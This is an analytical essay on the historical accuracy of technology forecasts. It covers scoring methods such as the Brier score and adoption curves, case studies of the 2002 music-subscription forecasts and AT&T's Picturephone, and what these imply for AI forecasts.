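# How accurate forecasts of technology have been, and what that says about forecasts of AI: from the 2002 music-subscription predictions to AI timelines

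## What a technology forecast claims and how its error is measured

A technology forecast is a statement about what a machine or service will be able to do, what it will cost, how many people will use it or what it will change. Companies rely on such forecasts when they build factories, and legislators rely on them when they write laws. A great deal of investment now depends on forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). According to El Colombiano's *Banco alemán cuestiona impacto económico de la IA*, Deutsche Bank expects the largest data-centre companies alone to invest more than five trillion dollars in five years. The bank also compared these expectations with a long history of convincing technology predictions that failed, some because they were too optimistic and others because they were too pessimistic.

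Many people draw a stronger conclusion from that history. In *Why does nobody see new technology coming?*, the science writer Matt Ridley concludes that there is no such thing as an expert on the future, and he reads every essay on the impact of AI with that in mind. His examples include the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called talk of nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933, and Steve Ballmer of Microsoft, who gave the iPhone no chance of a significant market share in 2007. Ridley also includes a parliamentary committee he sat on, whose 2018 report on AI never uses the phrase "large language model". Others cite Steve Jobs, who dismissed music subscriptions in the early 2000s. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) uses one failed forecast, by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about radiologists, to argue against regulating AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied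 past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had already encountered a narrower claim, that the AI field has a habit of over-hype.

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. Experts made confident forecasts about earlier technologies.
2. A large share of those forecasts turned out wrong.
3. Today's forecasts of AI resemble them in whatever made them wrong.
4. So forecasts of AI deserve little weight.

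Nobody disputes the first premise. The second is about a proportion, so checking it requires a count. Whether the third holds depends on what we choose to compare, since it claims a similarity. Both also rely on the word "wrong", which covers several quite different failures.

### Four kinds of forecast

A technology forecast can predict a capability, a price, adoption or an effect. An engineer in 1946 might have predicted that televisions would show colour pictures within ten years, which is a capability forecast. A manufacturer might have predicted what a colour set would cost in 1960, which is a price forecast. "Half of all households will own one by 1970" is an adoption forecast, and "cinemas will close" is an effect forecast. Any of these can come true while the others fail. For example, colour television could arrive on schedule while the public waits for cheaper sets, and cinemas could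 stay open even if every household owned a set. Capability depends mostly on research, price also on the scale of production, adoption also on buyers and rival products, and effects on how everyone else responds.

Scientific American's *The Worst Tech Predictions of All Time* lists film producer Darryl Zanuck's 1946 prediction that television would lose any market it won after six months, because people would tire of staring at a plywood box. This was an adoption forecast, so Zanuck could have been right about every technical property of the set and still have been wrong about whether people would keep watching it.

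The commentator Richard Hanania applies the same division to AI in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He argues that people who predicted very fast improvement in AI have been right, but that the economic growth and job losses others expected have not appeared. This is one writer's reading, but even if it is wrong, how well someone has forecast a technology's capability is weak evidence of how well they can forecast its effects, and vice versa.

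### Direction, timing and level

Zanuck made an error of direction, because he expected television to fail and it succeeded. A timing error is milder in one sense, since the event does happen, but earlier or later than forecast. A level error concerns a quantity on a stated date and is measured as the ratio of forecast to outcome. A forecast of 20 million sets in use has a level error of 4 if the true number is 5 million, and 0.25 if it is 80 million.

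A forecast can be right about what will happen but useless as a guide to when. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, lists the prediction as falsified and notes that IBM's Deep Blue took the title in 1997. The forecast had a lead time (the span between the making of a forecast and its date) of ten years, and its timing error was 29 years. It correctly predicted that machines could beat the best human players, but it would have badly misled anyone deciding when to invest in a chess computer.

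In Techdirt's 2008 blog post *Things I Was Wrong About*, the writer admits that he had expected virtual assistants to be everywhere long before that. One reader replied that he had believed in the mobile web in the 1990s, when it was impossible, and had stopped believing in it just before it became possible.

Lead time also affects whether forecasts are too high or too low. Ridley credits the computer scientist Roy Amara with the remark that people overestimate the impact of a new technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. If Amara was right, a single forecast can be too high for year five and too low for year thirty.

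### Resolution, scoring and calibration

To grade a forecast, someone must first decide whether it came true. This decision, called the forecast's resolution, is only as good as the rules the forecaster set beforehand. The economist Paul Krugman wrote in 1998, in a line that Ridley quotes, that by 2005 or so the internet's effect on the economy would prove no greater than the fax machine's. He gave a date but didn't specify whether to measure the effect by productivity, prices or the number of firms, so two honest judges could disagree about whether he was right.

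Even a precise number cannot be scored as a forecast if nobody commits to it. Early in 2026 the firm Citrini Research published a memo in which AI drives American unemployment to 10.2 per cent by June 2028. That figure is specific enough to test, but The Business Times' *If everything is an AI crisis, then nothing is* complains that Citrini called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", which leaves its writers free to disown the figure. The economist Storm charges more broadly that the heads of AI companies flood the public with "unfalsifiable predictions". To the extent that he is right, those statements cannot count for or against anyone's record.

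Meteorologists get their answers within days, and they worked out much of the method for grading. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score for forecasters who state probabilities. In the form now common for yes-or-no events it is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 80 per cent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's own version adds up the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice these values.

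The error is squared so that a forecaster does best by stating what he actually believes. Suppose an event happens 70 per cent of the time. A forecaster who says 70 per cent will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.25 he would average by saying 50 per cent or the 0.30 by saying 100 per cent. Statisticians such as Kolassa therefore class the Brier score as a "proper" scoring rule. Brier remarked that a forecaster who writes down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them fools nobody but himself. Ballmer's "no chance", taken literally as a probability of zero, scores 1, the worst possible.

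A forecaster is calibrated if events to which he gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, and so on for every other probability he gives. Calibration is desirable, but it doesn't require skill. In one set of ten forecasts that Brier prints, it rained three times. A forecaster with no skill who said 30 per cent every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have scored 0.42 on Brier's scale, worse than the 0.19 of the actual forecaster, who distinguished wet occasions from dry ones with some success. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. If a person makes only one prediction about AI, at 70 per cent, it can't show whether he is well calibrated.

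When there are few forecasts to go on, we can estimate how often something like the present case happens from a reference class, a set of similar past cases. The estimate depends heavily on which class we choose. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups fears of AI with fears of nuclear war, overpopulation and resource depletion, none of which has ended civilization as predicted. The rate of fulfilment in that class is zero, but it could hardly be otherwise, because no one would be left to record a prediction that came true. The article acknowledges that each prediction of doom has its own reasoning and needs its own evaluation. Hanania mentions a class that supports the opposite conclusion, made up of forecasts that AI would never do things it later did. No rule determines the correct class, but a class that mixes different kinds of forecast and lead times will give a rate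 that applies to none of them.

### The adoption curve

Adoption forecasts have a difficulty of their own. A few people take up a new product at first, then a great many within a short span, then the remainder slowly, so that a graph of the running total looks like a stretched letter S. The sociologist Everett Rogers, in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), sorted buyers into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards. Frank Bass's *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) put the process into an equation:

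n(t) = [p + q × N(t)/M] × [M − N(t)]

Here n(t) is the number of new buyers in year t, N(t) the number who have bought so far, and M the number who ever will. The second bracket is the number who have yet to buy, and the first is the chance that any one of them buys this year. That chance has a constant part, p, for buying that doesn't depend on the example of others, and a part that grows with the share who already own the product, at a rate set by q. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn call p and q the coefficients of innovation and imitation in *The Bass Model*. Bass tested the model on eleven household durables and used it to forecast sales of colour television sets.

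When p is very small, the Bass curve becomes the logistic curve, in which the share of eventual buyers who have bought by year t is 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))). The growth rate k equals q, and t₀ is the midpoint, the year in which half have bought. *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives average values of q between 0.38 and 0.53. Suppose a forecaster expects a growth rate of 0.5 and a midpoint in year ten. The table compares that forecast with two slightly different outcomes, one in which the same curve starts two years late and one in which the starting share is the same but the growth rate is 0.4.

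| Year | Forecast | Two years late | Growth rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 2.9% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 27% | 27% |
| 15 | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 20 | 99% | 98% | 95% |

In year two the three curves are about one percentage point apart. By year ten the forecast is too high by 23 points, a level error of nearly 1.9, and by year twenty the error has almost disappeared. Whether a critic calls the forecast a blunder or excellent therefore depends on whether they check it in year ten or year twenty.

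Waiting for a few years of sales and fitting the curve to them helps less than one would hope, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly*. The logistic curve solves the equation y′ = k·y·(1 − y/L), where y is the number of adopters, y′ its rate of change and L the ceiling. While y is small, 1 − y/L is close to 1, and growth is exponential at rate k whatever the ceiling. Early data therefore give a decent estimate of the growth rate but almost no information about the ceiling or the midpoint. Sandberg and colleagues construct curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 that coincide exactly until each reaches half its ceiling, so even perfect early data could not separate them.

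The fitted curves also err in a regular way. Sandberg and colleagues find that they tend to place the midpoint near the present. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* reports that the estimated ceiling is often close to the latest count of adopters, which leads the forecaster to conclude that a growing product has nearly finished growing. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, describes a study that used 35,000 simulated fits to produce tables of the uncertainty to expect at each stage of the curve. The tables offer some help, but the simulated data followed S-curves, and the forecaster does not know whether a real product will.

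AI adoption is at this stage, and *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) finds only a handful of formal models of it. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) gives three very different growth rates that a forecaster might use. A logistic fit to McKinsey's surveys of firms gives 0.25, a fit to American job advertisements gives 0.13 with a midpoint in 2030, and the paper's own model assumes 0.85 for AI agents in its top tier of regions. If these are yearly rates, adoption would take about 18, 34 and 5 years respectively to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The rates needn't agree, because they measure different things, but using the wrong one can make a forecast wrong by more than a decade.

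### Lists of famous failures

Most people know the record of technology forecasting from lists of the worst predictions ever made. An error rate is the number of failed forecasts divided by the total number of forecasts, and it can't be calculated from these lists because they include only some of the failures and omit the total. A list of 25 failures would imply an error rate of at least 50% if experts of the time made 50 forecasts, but at least 0.5% if they made 5,000.

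The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions labels each entry either "falsified" or "open". It has no label for forecasts that came true, so every closed entry is a failure, and would be even if forecasters had been right nine times in ten, which means the archive can't be used to measure how often they are wrong.

People also remember forecasts selectively, though less openly. Lists of bad predictions collect absolute claims by famous people that failed completely, not cautious forecasts that missed by 15 per cent. Scientific American's list includes T.A.M. Craven, a member of the American communications regulator, who said in 1961 that satellites had practically no chance of improving telephone or television service in the United States. It leaves out Arthur C. Clarke, who, as Ridley acknowledges, had foreseen communications satellites. Some entries may not be genuine. Scientific American concedes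 that there is no evidence Bill Gates ever said that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, perhaps the most quoted bad prediction of all.

Experts erred in different directions on different lists. Rutherford, Krugman and Ballmer expected too little of a technology, while the early forecasters in the Archive, from Simon and Newell in 1958 to the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988, expected too much too soon. A reader would raise today's forecasts of AI to correct for the first mistake, but lower them to correct for the second.

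Selecting successes also causes bias. Firms often forecast a new product's sales from the sales curves of earlier products, but Lilien and colleagues warn that most of the past data describe products that succeeded, which makes the forecasts too optimistic. They add that little is known about how the failures sold. The remedy for both kinds of selection is to choose forecasts or products by a rule that ignores how they turned out, and then grade all of them. Several research teams have since done this with hundreds of forecasts.

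## Paid music by subscription: the forecasts of 2002 and what happened

In the early 2000s Steve Jobs, the head of Apple, told record companies that people would not pay for music by subscription. Subscriptions now bring in more than half of the American record industry's revenue. Around the time Jobs said this, two research firms, Jupiter Media Metrix and Forrester, forecast how much Americans would spend on music, and the singer David Bowie predicted that the whole business would change within ten years. These forecasts disagreed about the same market, so we can compare them directly, but which looks best depends on the year we check.

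### The market in 2002

In July 2001 a copyright suit by the record industry shut down Napster, a service through which millions of people had swapped songs for free. The major record companies hoped to replace it with services that charged a monthly fee. Sony and Vivendi Universal backed Pressplay, while Warner, EMI and BMG backed MusicNet. Both opened in December 2001. According to MacManus, in *2002*, neither service would license its songs to the other, so each offered only about half the music available. Customers could stream songs but lost access if they stopped paying.

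Rhapsody, which also launched at the end of 2001, was much closer to today's services. By July 2002 it had agreements with all five major labels, and subscribers could listen to as many songs as they liked for a monthly fee. Unlimited listening by subscription was therefore possible in 2002, at least for someone at a computer with a good connection. Nobody knew how many people would pay for it, so most of the forecasts below are about adoption.

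There were reasons for doubt. New, free file-sharing services such as Kazaa had replaced Napster. HispanicAd's *Bumpy Road From Free To Fee* reported that 70 per cent of the online adults Jupiter surveyed in March 2002 could not understand why anyone would pay for content online.

### Jupiter and Forrester

In July 2001, before the labels' two services, Pressplay and MusicNet, had opened, Jupiter forecast that Americans would spend about $1.2 billion on music subscriptions in 2006 and another $700 million on single downloads. It put subscription spending for 2001 at $3 million, so it expected a 400-fold increase in five years. ClickZ's *Online Music Sales Grow, Labels Prepare for Digital Downloads* also described a Jupiter survey in which 59 per cent of music fans were interested in an online subscription. Respondents most wanted to be able to copy the songs they downloaded (48 per cent)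 and play them on any device (36 per cent), but neither service was going to allow this at launch.

Jupiter soon cut its forecast for subscriptions to $1.0 billion, and its forecast for all digital music from $1.9 billion to $1.6 billion. Sources differ on the date of the cut. HispanicAd's *Subscriptions Will Account For Most Of US Digital Music Sales In 2006* (2001), a copy of Jupiter's press release, is dated 23 December 2001. However, E-Commerce Times' *Jupiter* reported that the cut came six months after the July forecast and that Pressplay and MusicNet had appeared "last month". idobi's *Jupiter Media Metrix slashes online music forecast* places both launches in December. January 2002 is therefore the better date, which gives the forecast a lead time of about five years.

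Jupiter blamed a weak economy, lower spending on music and the late arrival of the two services. It still expected rapid growth. ClickZ's *Stop the Music* reports that Jupiter forecast $0.2 billion from subscriptions in 2003, $0.4 billion in 2004, $0.8 billion in 2005 and $1.0 billion in 2006. Jupiter also expected subscriptions to be the leading form of digital music by the end of 2003.

Jupiter also kept lowering its broadest forecast, which covered all music bought online, including CDs sent by post. In January 2002 it expected this market to reach $5.5 billion in 2006. Later that year it expected $5.1 billion in 2007, and in July 2003, as Zee News reported, only $3.3 billion in 2008. MacTech's *Jupiter cuts online music forecast* (2003) adds that the firm now expected subscriptions and downloads together to bring in no more than $80 million in 2003, when eighteen months earlier it had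 expected $200 million from subscriptions alone.

In the spring of 2002 Jupiter expected digital music sales to reach $1.7 billion by 2006. By July 2004 it was forecasting that amount for 2009, according to MacTech's *Digital music sales to more than double this year* (2004). Throughout, the firm expected subscriptions to eventually earn more than downloads. Its analyst David Card thought a "celestial jukebox", a service with every song on demand, was in sight but would appeal only to enthusiasts for now, according to Digital Lifestyles' *Survey* (2004).

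In 2002 Forrester forecast that digital music revenue would reach $2.1 billion by 2007, or 17 per cent of the music business, once customers could pay by the song or album. Forrester's *Downloads Did Not Cause The Music Slump, But They Can Cure It* sets out three conditions that any paid service had to meet: music from every label, the right to copy songs onto a CD or portable player, and the option to buy without subscribing. Forrester thought the labels would take until 2005 to accept these conditions. It also forecast that downloads would return the record industry to growth.

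### Bowie's running water

David Bowie made his forecast in an interview with Jon Pareles of the New York Times, published on 9 June 2002 as *David Bowie, 21st-Century Entrepreneur*. Pareles (2002) presented him as one of rock's cleverest businessmen. Bowie expected an "absolute transformation" of music within ten years and was "fully confident" that copyright would no longer exist by then, a prediction Techdirt quoted the next day in *Bowie On The Future Of Copyright* (2002). He said that music would become like running water or electricity, and that musicians would have to tour a great deal because concerts would be the only unique thing left to sell. Ingram (2016), in *David Bowie Predicted the Future of Music Over a Decade Ago*, treats the interview as proof of Bowie's foresight.

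Bowie's claim about copyright had a date and a clear outcome, and it was false. The Next Web's *David Bowie's 2002 predictions about the future of music were pretty close* (2012) checked the claim when it came due and found that copyright still existed, despite the favourable headline. If we take "fully confident" to mean a probability of 100 per cent, his Brier score for this claim is 1, the worst possible.

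Bowie's comparison of music to running water is harder to grade. Techdirt's *David Bowie's Legacy On Copyright And The Future Of Music* called it "pretty accurate", and it does fit a monthly subscription to unlimited songs. But it would have fitted free copying over Kazaa just as well, and Bowie didn't say what share of listeners or revenue would count as success. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with his forecast that copyright would vanish. Streaming services pay record companies because those companies own rights that the law enforces, so copyright helped bring about paid streaming.

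### What Jobs said, and when

The best-known version of Jobs's claim comes from Goodell's interview *Steve Jobs*, which Rolling Stone published in December 2003, although people usually date the claim to 2002. Jobs recalled that during 18 months of talks, Apple had told the record companies that Pressplay and MusicNet would fail because people want to own their music. When Goodell objected that Rhapsody had already won over some critics, Jobs replied that the subscription model of buying music was "bankrupt" and that even the Second Coming might not sell by subscription.

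In another interview, on 28 April 2003, the day Apple opened its iTunes Music Store, Jobs said the talks had started almost a year and a half earlier, which would be around the end of 2001. Technologizer published the interview after his death in *Steve Jobs on the iTunes Music Store* (2011). So he probably did make the prediction in 2002, but the evidence is his own account, given after the services had already disappointed. In April 2003 he was describing the present when he said the subscription services had "completely failed".

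Jobs was also selling a rival product. Apple's store charged 99 cents a song, and Rhapsody subscribers had less reason to use it. This gave him a motive to sound more certain than he was, though it doesn't make his argument wrong. His subscriber count was also doubtful. He said Rhapsody, Pressplay and Musicmatch had about 50,000 subscribers in total, while Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, put Rhapsody alone at 250,000 that autumn.

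Jobs had two arguments, one from history and one from price. The argument from history was that people had bought singles, LPs, cassettes, 8-track tapes and CDs, so they would want to buy downloads. This appeal to a reference class is weak because, as Jobs himself said later in the interview, people could buy, rent or watch films in many legal ways, but the only legal way to get music had been to buy it. If people never had the option to rent music, their past purchases are weak evidence that they would prefer to own it.

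The argument from price was better. A subscription at $10 a month costs $120 a year and $1,200 a decade, and Jobs concluded that it was cheaper to buy. Apple's store sold songs for customers to keep at 99 cents each, so anyone who wanted fewer than ten new songs a month would save money there. Most people were in that position. The American record industry's sales in 2003 were $11.9 billion, or roughly $41 per person, so a year's subscription would have cost about three times what the average person spent on recorded music. But this comparison covers only the songs a person would have bought anyway and leaves out the value of being able to hear millions of others.

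Jobs repeated in 2004 that people wanted to own music, not rent it. By 2007 he was more careful. *Apple's streaming music problem* (Bradley, 2013) quotes him as saying that the subscription model had failed "so far", and he added "never say never".

### Who was right, and in which year

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade group for American record companies, publishes figures on paid services that let people stream or download songs for as long as they subscribe. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2011) reprints its figures for 2005 to 2009, and RIAA's *Paid Subscriptions Reach $6.4 Billion, 55.3% of Total US Revenue* (2026) gives those for 2025.

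| Year | Subscriptions (millions) | Revenue ($ millions) | Share of US music revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 1.3 | 149 | 1.2% |
| 2006 | 1.7 | 206 | 1.8% |
| 2007 | 1.8 | 201 | 1.9% |
| 2008 | 1.6 | 221 | 2.5% |
| 2009 | 1.2 | 213 | 2.8% |
| 2025 | 106.5 | 6,400 | 55.3% |

The revenue in the last row is not strictly comparable with the rest. Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025* (2026) explains that RIAA now reports wholesale revenue but used to report retail value. The change affects dollar amounts more than shares and is far too small to explain the difference between 2.8 and 55.3 per cent.

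Jupiter had forecast $1.0 billion for 2006. The outcome was $206.2 million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of about 4.8 (1,000 ÷ 206.2). The July 2001 forecast of $1.2 billion was too high by a factor of 5.8, so lowering it to $1.0 billion removed only a fifth of the excess.

Its forecasts for digital music as a whole were much better. In the next table, "phones" means music bought through mobile phones, a category in which the RIAA included ringtones. The research firms probably did not have ringtones in mind, so the table gives the level error without and with this revenue.

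| Forecast | Made | Amount | Outcome without phones | Level error without phones | Level error with phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jupiter, digital music in 2006 | July 2001 | $1.9bn | $1.08bn | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Jupiter, digital music in 2006 | January 2002 | $1.6bn | $1.08bn | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Forrester, digital music in 2007 | 2002 | $2.1bn | $1.46bn | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Jupiter, digital music in 2009 | July 2004 | $1.7bn | $2.24bn | 0.8 | 0.6 |

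Jupiter's forecast of the total for 2006 was closer than its forecast for subscriptions because it overestimated subscriptions and underestimated downloads, and the two errors partly cancelled. In January 2002 it expected about $0.6 billion from downloads in 2006, but downloads to computers brought in $0.88 billion. The total doesn't show that Jupiter expected subscriptions to bring in more than downloads, when the reverse happened.

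A forecaster who corrects for past optimism can easily overcorrect. The last row shows that after three years of cuts, Jupiter had become too pessimistic. Digital sales, excluding those on phones, passed $1.7 billion in 2008. Jupiter's 2002 forecast had put this two years too early, and its 2004 forecast put it a year too late.

Forrester's $2.1 billion came close to the actual figure partly because of a fad for ringtones that it hadn't forecast. RIAA's *Manufacturers' Unit Shipments and Retail Dollar Value* gives digital music 23 per cent of $10.4 billion in 2007, or about $2.4 billion, but $879 million of that came through phones. In 2009 full songs and videos made up only 19 per cent of phone revenue, and the rest was ringtones and ringbacks, the tunes that callers hear while they wait. RIAA recorded a fall of 28 per cent in phone revenue in 2010.

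Forrester was right about how people would pay. Apple's store met most of the firm's conditions in April 2003, about two years earlier than it had expected, and sales of single downloads rose from 139 million in 2004 to 367 million in 2005. But Forrester was wrong that downloads would end the industry's slump. Total revenue fell from $12.6 billion in 2002 to $7.7 billion in 2009. Forrester's forecast of a 17 per cent share for downloads was too low, mainly because CD sales collapsed.

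Jobs looked even better as his store grew the way he had hoped. He had told Goodell that he could see a path to a billion tracks a year sold online, by Apple and others, and American sales of single downloads passed a billion in 2008. Jupiter's belief that subscriptions would win looked worse each year. Downloads to computers brought in four times as much as subscriptions in 2006, and more than nine times as much by 2009. A critic writing about failed technology forecasts in 2009 could have cited Jupiter as an example and praised Jobs for understanding customers.

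Spotify, a Swedish service, reached the United States in 2011, and according to Bradley, about 20 million people paid for music subscriptions in 2012. In 2025 there were 837 million paid subscriptions worldwide, according to Particle's *Vinyl Tops $1 Billion in the U.S*, and streaming of all kinds, including free services with advertisements, brought in about 82 per cent of American music revenue. Jupiter correctly predicted that subscriptions would become the main way of paying for music, but its timing was badly wrong.

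The adoption curve from 2005 to 2009 would also have misled forecasters. Subscriptions rose to 1.8 million, levelled off and fell, as if the product had reached its ceiling. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve to those five years would probably have put the ceiling near 1.8 million, about a sixtieth of the number of subscriptions in 2025.

### A score for Jobs

Jobs gave no probability or date, so we can only score a more precise version of his forecast. Suppose he had given a 95 per cent probability, for each future year, that subscriptions would bring in less than a tenth of American music revenue.

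In 2006 the share was 1.8 per cent, so the claim was true and its Brier score is (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. The share passed a tenth during the 2010s, so for any later year the claim is false and its score is (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025, which is nearly the worst possible. The same forecast is therefore one of the best in this section when scored for 2006 and one of the worst when scored for 2025.

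His mistake in this version was to be as sure about the distant future as about the near one. If we score the forecasts for 2006 and 2025 together, he averages 0.45, worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50 per cent each time. Suppose a second forecaster shares his low opinion of subscriptions but admits that a lot can change in twenty years. She says 95 per cent for 2006 and only 60 per cent for 2025. She is also on the wrong side in 2025, but her scores are 0.0025 and 0.36, an average of 0.18. She beats him without foreseeing Spotify, because she lowered her confidence as the lead time grew.

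### Why subscriptions failed first and succeeded later

People have attributed the change to fuller catalogues, lower prices, better licences, free versions, smartphones and faster mobile data. All of these explanations are plausible, but several of these developments happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. We can still see from the early services which ones were not enough by themselves.

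The poor catalogues of Pressplay and MusicNet surely put people off, but they can't fully explain why so few subscribed. Rhapsody had licences from all five major labels by July 2002, and four years later the American services together still had only 1.7 million subscribers. But a label's licence did not necessarily cover all its artists. Jobs told Goodell that Apple had to persuade many of the most successful musicians one by one, because their contracts gave them control over online sales. Rhapsody's catalogue may have had gaps for the same reason.

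Price explains even less of the growth in subscribers. Jobs used a figure of $10 a month in 2003, revenue per subscriber in 2006 was about the same, and Bradley gives about $10 for the services of 2013. American consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter between 2003 and 2013, so the later subscriber was paying about $8 in 2003 money. A discount of a fifth would win some customers, but the number of subscribers grew many times over. It also kept growing after the services raised their prices. RouteNote attributes the growth in revenue in 2025 to both new subscribers and recent price rises.

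Jupiter attributed the first cut to its forecast to delay. It had expected Pressplay and MusicNet to open in the summer or autumn of 2001, but they opened in December. Even if the whole schedule had slipped by a full year, subscriptions would have brought in $0.8 billion in 2006, the amount Jupiter had expected for 2005. They brought in about a quarter of that. The labels' slowness to grant rights may have done more damage than the launch dates suggest, since it also limited what customers could do with the songs. In 2003 Michael Bebel, the president of the relaunched Napster, called rights the biggest impediment to the market, but he was negotiating for them at the time.

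Bradley gives most of the credit to smartphones, which let people play any song anywhere without owning it. Jupiter's survey of June 2001 supports him, because it shows that people wanted to play songs on any device years before they could know how the market would turn out. The timing fits his explanation less well, because the number of American subscribers fell in the two years after Apple launched the iPhone in 2007. Smartphones may not have been common enough yet, or people may also have needed a service that made good use of them.

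Some evidence supports the second possibility. Spotify opened in Sweden in 2008, three years before it reached the United States. Bradley reports that by 2013 only one in ten Swedes downloaded music, compared with three in ten Americans. People in both countries could buy smartphones, so the phones alone don't explain the gap. The comparison is rough because it covers only two countries and doesn't include how many Swedes had bought downloads before Spotify.

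The evidence for free versions is weaker. Bradley estimates that 80 million people used services such as Pandora and Slacker, which offered both free and paid versions. That was four times the number who paid for subscriptions. We can't tell from these figures whether free listening taught people to stream or gave them a reason not to pay.

Jobs's explanation was that people want to own music, and some still do: Americans spent more than $1 billion on vinyl records in 2025. But most customers in 2003 were rejecting services that tied them to a computer and, in the case of Pressplay and MusicNet, lacked half the songs. Jobs treated their reaction to those services as a permanent preference. Ted Cohen of the record company EMI made a more cautious forecast in July 2003. He said that everyone had been running from one model to another, and that the models were "going to co-exist". They co-existed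 in 2009, when downloads led, and they still do.

### A bet with numbers in it

In 2002 Jim Griffin bet the computer engineer Gordon Bell that by 2010 a profitable video-on-demand service would offer 10,000 titles to 5 million subscribers. They made the bet on Long Bets, a website for public bets about the distant future. Bell argued that companies had imagined such services for years and that progress had been "nil". Griffey's *Long Bet* lists Bell's other reasons, including slow connections and a doubt that five million people would want to watch films on a computer screen. Like Jobs, Bell was judging the future by the poor products of the day.

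When the two men made the bet, Netflix rented out discs by post and had no streaming service. VideoNuze reported that the streaming service it later launched had reached 12,000 titles, and that by the middle of 2010 the company had just over 15 million subscribers. Netflix was profitable, and Griffin won the bet.

Even these terms were ambiguous. In June 2002 a reader asked whether the whole company had to make a profit or only its video-on-demand business, and a year later another asked whether discs sent by mail would count. The Mary Sue's *Netflix Wins a Bet from 8 Years Ago* quotes both comments. The questions mattered because Netflix was still mailing discs in 2010 and its subscriber and profit figures covered the whole company. Griffin had a wide margin on subscriber numbers, at least, since he needed only a third of Netflix's subscribers to be using the streaming service.

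Jobs never agreed to terms like these. If he had bet that the US would not reach 5 million music subscribers by 2010, he would almost certainly have won, because it had only 1.2 million in 2009.

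## Two telephone forecasts: the Picturephone and the mobile phone

Jupiter and Jobs made opposite mistakes about the same product. AT&T, which controlled about 80 per cent of America's local telephone lines until its break-up in 1984, made both mistakes when it forecast the adoption of two products. It expected people to want the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, but almost nobody did. It also expected fewer than a million Americans to subscribe to mobile phones by 2000, but more than 100 million did.

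### The Picturephone

AT&T demonstrated the Picturephone at the 1964 World's Fair and began selling the service in Pittsburgh on 1 July 1970. The project cost nearly half a billion dollars, according to *Stories of Tech Failure* (Crotty, 2014). The service launched with 38 sets at eight companies, peaked at 453 users in early 1973 and had five sets still in use at the end of July 1974, according to the Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website whose numbers need some caution. AT&T had given up selling the service nationwide in 1973, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*.

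AT&T admitted that widespread use in homes was unlikely before the 1990s, so its spending makes sense only if it expected many business customers sooner. Even if each customer had paid $2,000 a year and the service had cost nothing to run, AT&T would have needed 25,000 customers for ten years to earn back $500 million, about 55 times as many as it ever had.

The Picturephone had obvious faults. Its black-and-white screen was about five inches square and had about half as many lines as a television, and the sound and image did not stay in sync. Even at that quality, Invention & Technology reports, the picture took up about 300 times as much bandwidth as the voice.

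### What a set is worth when nobody else has one

People can use a Picturephone only to see others who have one. Economists call this a network effect: the value of a product to each user depends on how many others use it. Suppose a picture makes a call worth $1 more, a subscriber makes 200 calls a month, and the service adds $50 to the monthly bill. The subscriber benefits only if more than 50 of those calls, or a quarter, go to people with sets. Below that share, people cancel, which lowers the share for everyone else and leads more of them to cancel. Above it, each new subscriber makes the service more attractive to others.

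A new service starts with s near zero, so the company has to raise s past the threshold, for instance by lending sets to a whole group of people who often call each other. Mobile phones never had this problem, because the first subscriber could call any ordinary telephone.

The Bass model captures only part of this. It allows for imitation, but it has no threshold and its buyers never leave, so its running total cannot fall. Picturephone use, however, fell from 453 users to five sets in about eighteen months.

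Noll offers a simpler explanation in *Anatomy of a failure*, which is that most businesses and households had little need to see the person they were talking to. He argues that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the failure, and that for some users the picture may have made a call worse. By his explanation, the $1 in the example above would be close to zero, so no number of other subscribers would make the service worth buying. Noll had done market research as a district manager at AT&T, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*.

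Both explanations fit the collapse in users, so we need other evidence to choose between them. According to a library catalogue's summary of *Anatomy of a failure*, customers liked the innovation but did not want to use it themselves. This supports Noll's explanation, although some people may have said no because nobody they knew had a set. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask people what they would pay if everyone they called had a Picturephone, and what they would pay if almost nobody did. A demonstration can't show the effect of having few people to call, because it always has a set at both ends.

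Kraut and Fish (1995) replied in *Prospects for video telephony* that Noll had overstated the case. They pointed to recent field trials in which people kept using video phones, and expected home users to make mostly routine social calls.

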